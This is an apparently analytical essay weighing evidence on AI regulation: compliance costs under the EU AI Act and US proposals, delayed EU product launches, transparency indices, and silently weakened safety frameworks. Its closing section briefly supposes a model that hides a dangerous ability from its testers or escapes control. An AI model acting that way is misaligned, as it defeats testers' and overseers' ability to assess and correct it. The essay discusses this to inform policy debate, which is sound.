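British ministers say that binding duties could leave the country without access to models, and MPs say that safety rules would speed adoption. There is little evidence for either claim, because the laws that could test them are so new. California's duties began in January 2026, and the European Commission could not enforce its rules for models until August. Most published estimates of cost are therefore forecasts, many from organisations that were campaigning for or against a law. The evidence on openness is better, because researchers can read what developers publish and compare it from year to year.

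### What compliance costs a developer

The most detailed cost forecast for foundation models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo from a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation, rather than the final law. It assumed that a developer would assign five extra staff to each model for at least three months at San Francisco salaries, pay for a second outside evaluation after failing the first, and spend €360,000 on documentation and quality management.

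Compliance costs about €981,000 for a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold in the final Act. That total consists of €483,000 for internal evaluation, €138,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 in fixed costs. The Future Society put the total investment in such a model at €234 million, so compliance adds about 0.42 per cent.

The share looks small partly because the €234 million includes buying all the chips, which the developer can reuse for its next model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of training a threshold-level model at tens of millions of euros. At €30 million, the same compliance bill would be 3.3 per cent of the training cost. The share is similar for GPT-4, whose training run cost about $41 million, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an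 NPT for AI* (2025). The memo's compliance costs for GPT-4 are between 2 and 3 per cent of that.

| Who pays, and for what | Compliance cost | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, draft EU duties | €981,000 | €234 million investment, including chips | 0.42% |
| Frontier developer, draft EU duties | €981,000 | €30 million training run | 3.3% |
| Small firm, high-risk product | €400,000 | €2 million annual budget | 20% |
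| Small firm, technical documentation only | €25,000 | €2 million annual budget | 1.25% |

The forecast may well be too low, because it leaves out incident reporting and protection against skilled hackers, both of which the final rules or the Code of Practice require in some form. But for the largest developers, compliance would be a small share of spending even if the forecast were far too low. In the memo's model, ten times as much computation raises the investment more than eightfold but the compliance cost by only 44 per cent, to about €1.4 million. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that training programmes for 2026's frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Even if compliance cost ten times the forecast, it would be less than 5 per cent of a €300 million programme.

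The table's €400,000 for a small firm relates to a different set of rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites it as the highest estimate for making a system comply with the AI Act, along with the often-quoted claim that the Act adds up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 paper by Moritz Laurer and two colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank. They wrote the paper to correct misreadings of the figure, which applies only to high-risk systems whose makers have none of the required procedures in place.

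The Union has postponed these rules on uses until December 2027 or later. A small company that trains a model below the upper tier mainly has to provide documentation. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk system would cost €20,000 to €30,000. If documenting a small model costs about the same, a firm with a €2 million budget would spend a little over 1 per cent of it on documentation, plus the cost of a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

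American estimates are rougher. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines a rule proposed under President Biden that would have made developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. At $100 an hour, roughly what Californian economists assumed for a lawyer, that is about $33,000 per company. Three industry groups called the estimate far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500. Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Congressional auditors found that one understated the burden of a form by as much as $270 million and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

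Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked chatbots to estimate the compliance hours instead. ChatGPT, Grok and Claude put the first year of the federal rule at 280, 380 and 1,140 hours respectively. For a draft of New York's RAISE Act that included regular outside audits, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports answers from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. These estimates are weak evidence, since those for the federal rule differ by a factor of four and the chatbots had no records of actual costs to check. But even the highest estimate reported by Rinehart, a critic of the legislation, comes to only $281,000 at $100 an hour. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million, which would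 make the compliance cost less than 0.3 per cent of the cost of one training run.

The same method gives a much larger total for a rule on how AI is used. Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill*, estimated that a bill on automated decisions would cost an individual firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The bill would have covered ordinary businesses that use software to make important decisions, and these businesses far outnumber frontier developers.

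Opponents of the European rules also point to fines. In *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, Nagrath (2026) argues that the Act burdens American companies most because they supply most of the models and because the Union calculates the maximum fine from worldwide revenue. Nagrath writes for ITIF, a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies. She uses the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year. She cites the Act's highest ceiling, 7 per cent, which applies to banned practices, but the ceiling for models is 3 per cent. At that rate, Microsoft's maximum fine would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of its AI revenue.

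A fine that large could make a company cautious, but its expected cost depends on how often the Commission imposes fines and how large they are. By early December 2026, the Commission had not fined any model provider. Nagrath also claims that fines would leave American companies with less money to compete with China, but this is a prediction.

Delay probably costs more than paperwork. If a model earns €100 million a month in Europe, a one-month delay costs about a hundred times the €981,000 compliance bill, and its users also lose a month's benefit.

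### Products that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived late in the European Union in 2024 and 2025. The companies mostly attributed the delays to laws other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and released a limited version in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them; the licence for Llama 3.2 then excluded companies based in the EU | Data protection |
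| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | American users got it in October 2024 and EU users around April 2025 | Competition |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | American users got it in December 2024 and EU users at the end of February 2025 | OpenAI did not single out one law |
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods | It launched elsewhere in September 2025 and in the EU that December | Competition |

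Meta's dispute was about whether it could train on Europeans' public posts. The Irish data protection regulator, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had asked it to wait. When Meta withheld the Llama models, it complained more broadly about an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, but Axios reported at the time that its problem was with data protection law, not the AI Act. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to open some iPhone functions to rivals.

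The timing also makes the AI Act an unlikely cause of most of these delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, after companies had delayed the first four products. A company may hold a product back because it expects a law, so the Act could have had some influence earlier. However, users in Britain, which has no AI Act, waited for Sora as long as EU users did.

Companies' explanations for delays are also part of their lobbying. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delays while it was fighting that law, and delays that annoy customers put pressure on officials. But whichever law was responsible, someone in Madrid who wanted the translation feature still went without it for about three months.

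The best-documented delays to model releases in 2026 came from safety concerns in the United States, even though it has no federal law on frontier models. Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request.

### Apps that nobody built

A list of delayed products covers only what companies announced, and small firms rarely announce that they dropped an idea because of a new law. The closest evidence on such losses comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law that took effect in May 2018.

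Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). About a third of the available apps left the store as the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by half. Using a model of the market, the economists estimated that the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third in the long run.

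Most of the apps that left had few users, so losing them did little harm. The new apps that were never launched matter more, because nobody can predict which new apps will succeed. Suppose developers would have launched 10,000 apps and one in 100 would have become popular. If a law stops half of them at random, the public loses about 50 popular apps.

The study has limits even as evidence about the GDPR. The law affected app makers across the world at the same time, so no comparable group of apps was unaffected, and other changes in the store may have contributed to the results. The economists also set out to measure the cost of lost innovation, not the value of better privacy.

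The GDPR is a weak analogy for rules on foundation models because it applies to almost anyone who handles Europeans' personal data, including a student with one app. The AI Act's strictest duties for models apply to companies that train them with more than 10^25 operations, and California's main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million. A small integrator that builds on their models has almost no duties under these rules. The analogy fits the Act's postponed rules for high-risk products much better, since thousands of small firms will have to follow those. It also suggests that a useful measurement in 2028 would be how many new hiring, education and medical tools appear in the Union after those rules start, compared with similar tools elsewhere.

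Rules for models could still reduce the number of new products indirectly, if developers raised their prices, restricted sensitive uses or left a market. So far the leading developers have stayed in Europe and California.

### Have legal duties made developers more open?

Most of the new laws require developers to disclose information. If the laws work, the first benefit should be that developers reveal more than they used to.

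Public disclosure got worse before the laws took full effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its main data sources. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The team came mainly from American universities, and one member joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final.

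The fall in scores exaggerates the decline in openness. According to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. The group of companies also changed, and only 30 per cent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent the year before. That unwillingness to take part is a sign of less openness. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost 6 or fewer.

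Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. This is poor evidence that the Code made them more open, because companies choose whether to sign, and those that were already open may have been more willing to. The Code was also only a few months old.

The AI Act's requirement to publish a summary of training data allows a more direct test, because the law specifies the document and the date. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty began, and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since then. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the summaries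 published in 2027 should show whether enforcement makes a difference.

Public documents may also miss some of what these laws achieve. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 developers had made uneven progress in publicly documenting their models' effects, while developers increasingly shared information in private. Researchers at Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies, reviewed more than 150 documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A confidential incident report to the Commission or to California's emergency office may help officials a great deal, but it doesn't help a hospital choose a supplier.

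### Safety frameworks, scored and compared

Developers' safety frameworks now have legal force in California and under the EU's Code, so their content matters more than when they were voluntary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept.

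The researchers worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for strict rules and helped to design the scoring criteria. Stricter or more lenient criteria would have produced different scores. The researchers also scored what companies wrote, so a careful company with a brief document could do badly. Their most useful result, which depends less on the choice of criteria, is that a company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Most developers could therefore promise much more without devising new commitments, which weakens the argument that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules.

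Frameworks can also weaken over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across successive versions of developers' frameworks. When an existing commitment changed in substance, the new version weakened, removed or moved it in 75 per cent of cases. For 64 per cent of the changes, the company's own account of the revision either omitted the change or described it too vaguely for a reader to learn of it. The accounts omitted 30 per cent of the changes altogether. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

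Google DeepMind, for example, had defined a danger level partly by AI's ability to double the rate of research progress. The new version of the definition dropped the number and referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress, although the announcement said the company had sharpened its definitions.

SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons for such changes. Zhu found that the share of poorly disclosed changes was 60 per cent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent in the five after it. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law failed, but they give no sign of improvement. The study's other main weakness is that AI models did much of the sorting and all of the independent checking, and often disagreed about which changes a company had described clearly enough.

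Zhu's explanation for the result is persuasive. The law requires companies to explain why a framework changed, which they can do without listing what changed. Requiring them to publish a marked-up copy would fix this at almost no cost, since any word processor can produce one. Anthropic has voluntarily published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

The laws have changed some behaviour. Anthropic now maintains a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows SB 53, and OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki. Both examples concern documentation and reporting, and it is too early to tell whether the duties have prevented any harm.

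### Do rules make people trust AI and use it?

The British MPs who want a regulator expect it to increase trust and therefore adoption. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case for outside checks, arguing that if buyers cannot tell which systems are trustworthy, some will avoid useful ones and others will adopt dangerous ones. This argument is sensible, but it rests on economic theory rather than measurement. The business lobby argues the opposite with no more evidence. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce writes that a coffee shop owner "will think twice" about using AI to expand into another state because state laws differ.

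Surveys support part of the MPs' case. For a 2025 report, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and fewer than half were willing to trust it. KPMG sells advice on AI governance, so it gains from a finding that people want more governance.

In the same survey, though, about two-thirds of people said they used AI regularly, so many were using something they did not trust. Trust and use were both higher in emerging economies than in rich ones, although rich countries have generally done more to regulate AI. A government therefore cannot assume that a new law will bring in new users, though this pattern does not show that rules reduce trust, since differences between countries have many causes.

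European businesses have adopted AI quickly since the Act became law. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 13.5 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. This counts against the prediction that the Act would stop businesses from using AI, but it does not show that the Act helped, because the tools improved greatly over the same period and most of the Act's rules for products had not yet taken effect.

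The link between safety and adoption is more plausible in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in such fields. A regulator could test this link by publishing error rates for the models behind some medical tools, then comparing hospitals' purchases of those tools with their purchases of similar tools without published error rates.

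### Resilience instead of control of models

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed this into a wider position. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on how fast capabilities improve. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand and recover from AI's failures and misuse. They regard this resilience as the most neglected defence, and alignment (training models to behave as intended) as only one of the many defences needed.

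Kapoor and colleagues' position implies that requirements other than model testing can also hold back useful AI. If AI designs a promising drug, patients still wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less reliable. If they are right, reforming the trials would help those patients much more than removing a month of model testing. They also criticise people who protect existing arrangements for their own sake, and give bans on legal advice from AI as an example.

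Highly capable models are expected to remain widely available, and no rule can recall an open-weight model. Society therefore needs defences that work whoever built the model, as well as rules aimed at models. For example, a hospital pharmacist could compare the drug instructions in every discharge letter with the patient's record. That check would catch a missing "not" from any LLM, including an open-weight one whose developer no longer exists. A power company could keep enough trained staff to run its network by hand. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

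These defences also cost money. Every hospital and power company has to pay for its own, whereas a developer can repair a fault once for everyone. So resilience is not a cheap substitute for all rules on models. It makes most sense for dangers that such rules cannot address or that nobody has foreseen.

The position is also consistent with disclosure duties. Kapoor and Bommasani helped produce the Transparency Index, and Narayanan advises it. A hospital can design a better check if it knows which errors the developer has already found. The position is harder to reconcile with licensing or limits on the speed of development, because these are most useful if governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce. So far it rests on argument and a research programme that has only just begun, and its proponents have not yet shown that resilience would reduce harm more cheaply than rules on models.

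### Harms that leave no second chance

People who want testing before release reply that resilience works only if a society can survive its mistakes and learn from them. Stelling and colleagues doubt that it would work for a weapon that kills millions or a model that escapes control, because the first accident could be irreversible. A model might also gain a dangerous ability before anyone has built a defence against it, or hide that ability from its testers. The evidence for this reply is indirect because nobody can count the catastrophes that a rule prevented. Supporters have to argue from laboratory tests and smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

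The reply is convincing for a narrow group of dangers. A hospital can correct a faulty letter, compensate the patient and learn from the case, but it can do little about an engineered pandemic. The reply does not justify holding back every powerful model, since delaying one that would have helped doctors also leads to deaths.

Pre-release rules and resilience can also support each other. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the software that runs power stations, and operators need 60 days to repair them. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers have 60 days to exploit the flaws. Giving the operators access 60 days before anyone else would remove most of that danger, and the public would still get the model. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Mythos Preview.

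How much it helps to delay a model's release depends on how quickly defenders can act. Companies can repair much of their software within weeks, so a short delay may be enough. But developing and distributing a vaccine against a new pathogen takes many months at best, so a 60-day head start would achieve little. The case for a longer delay is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.
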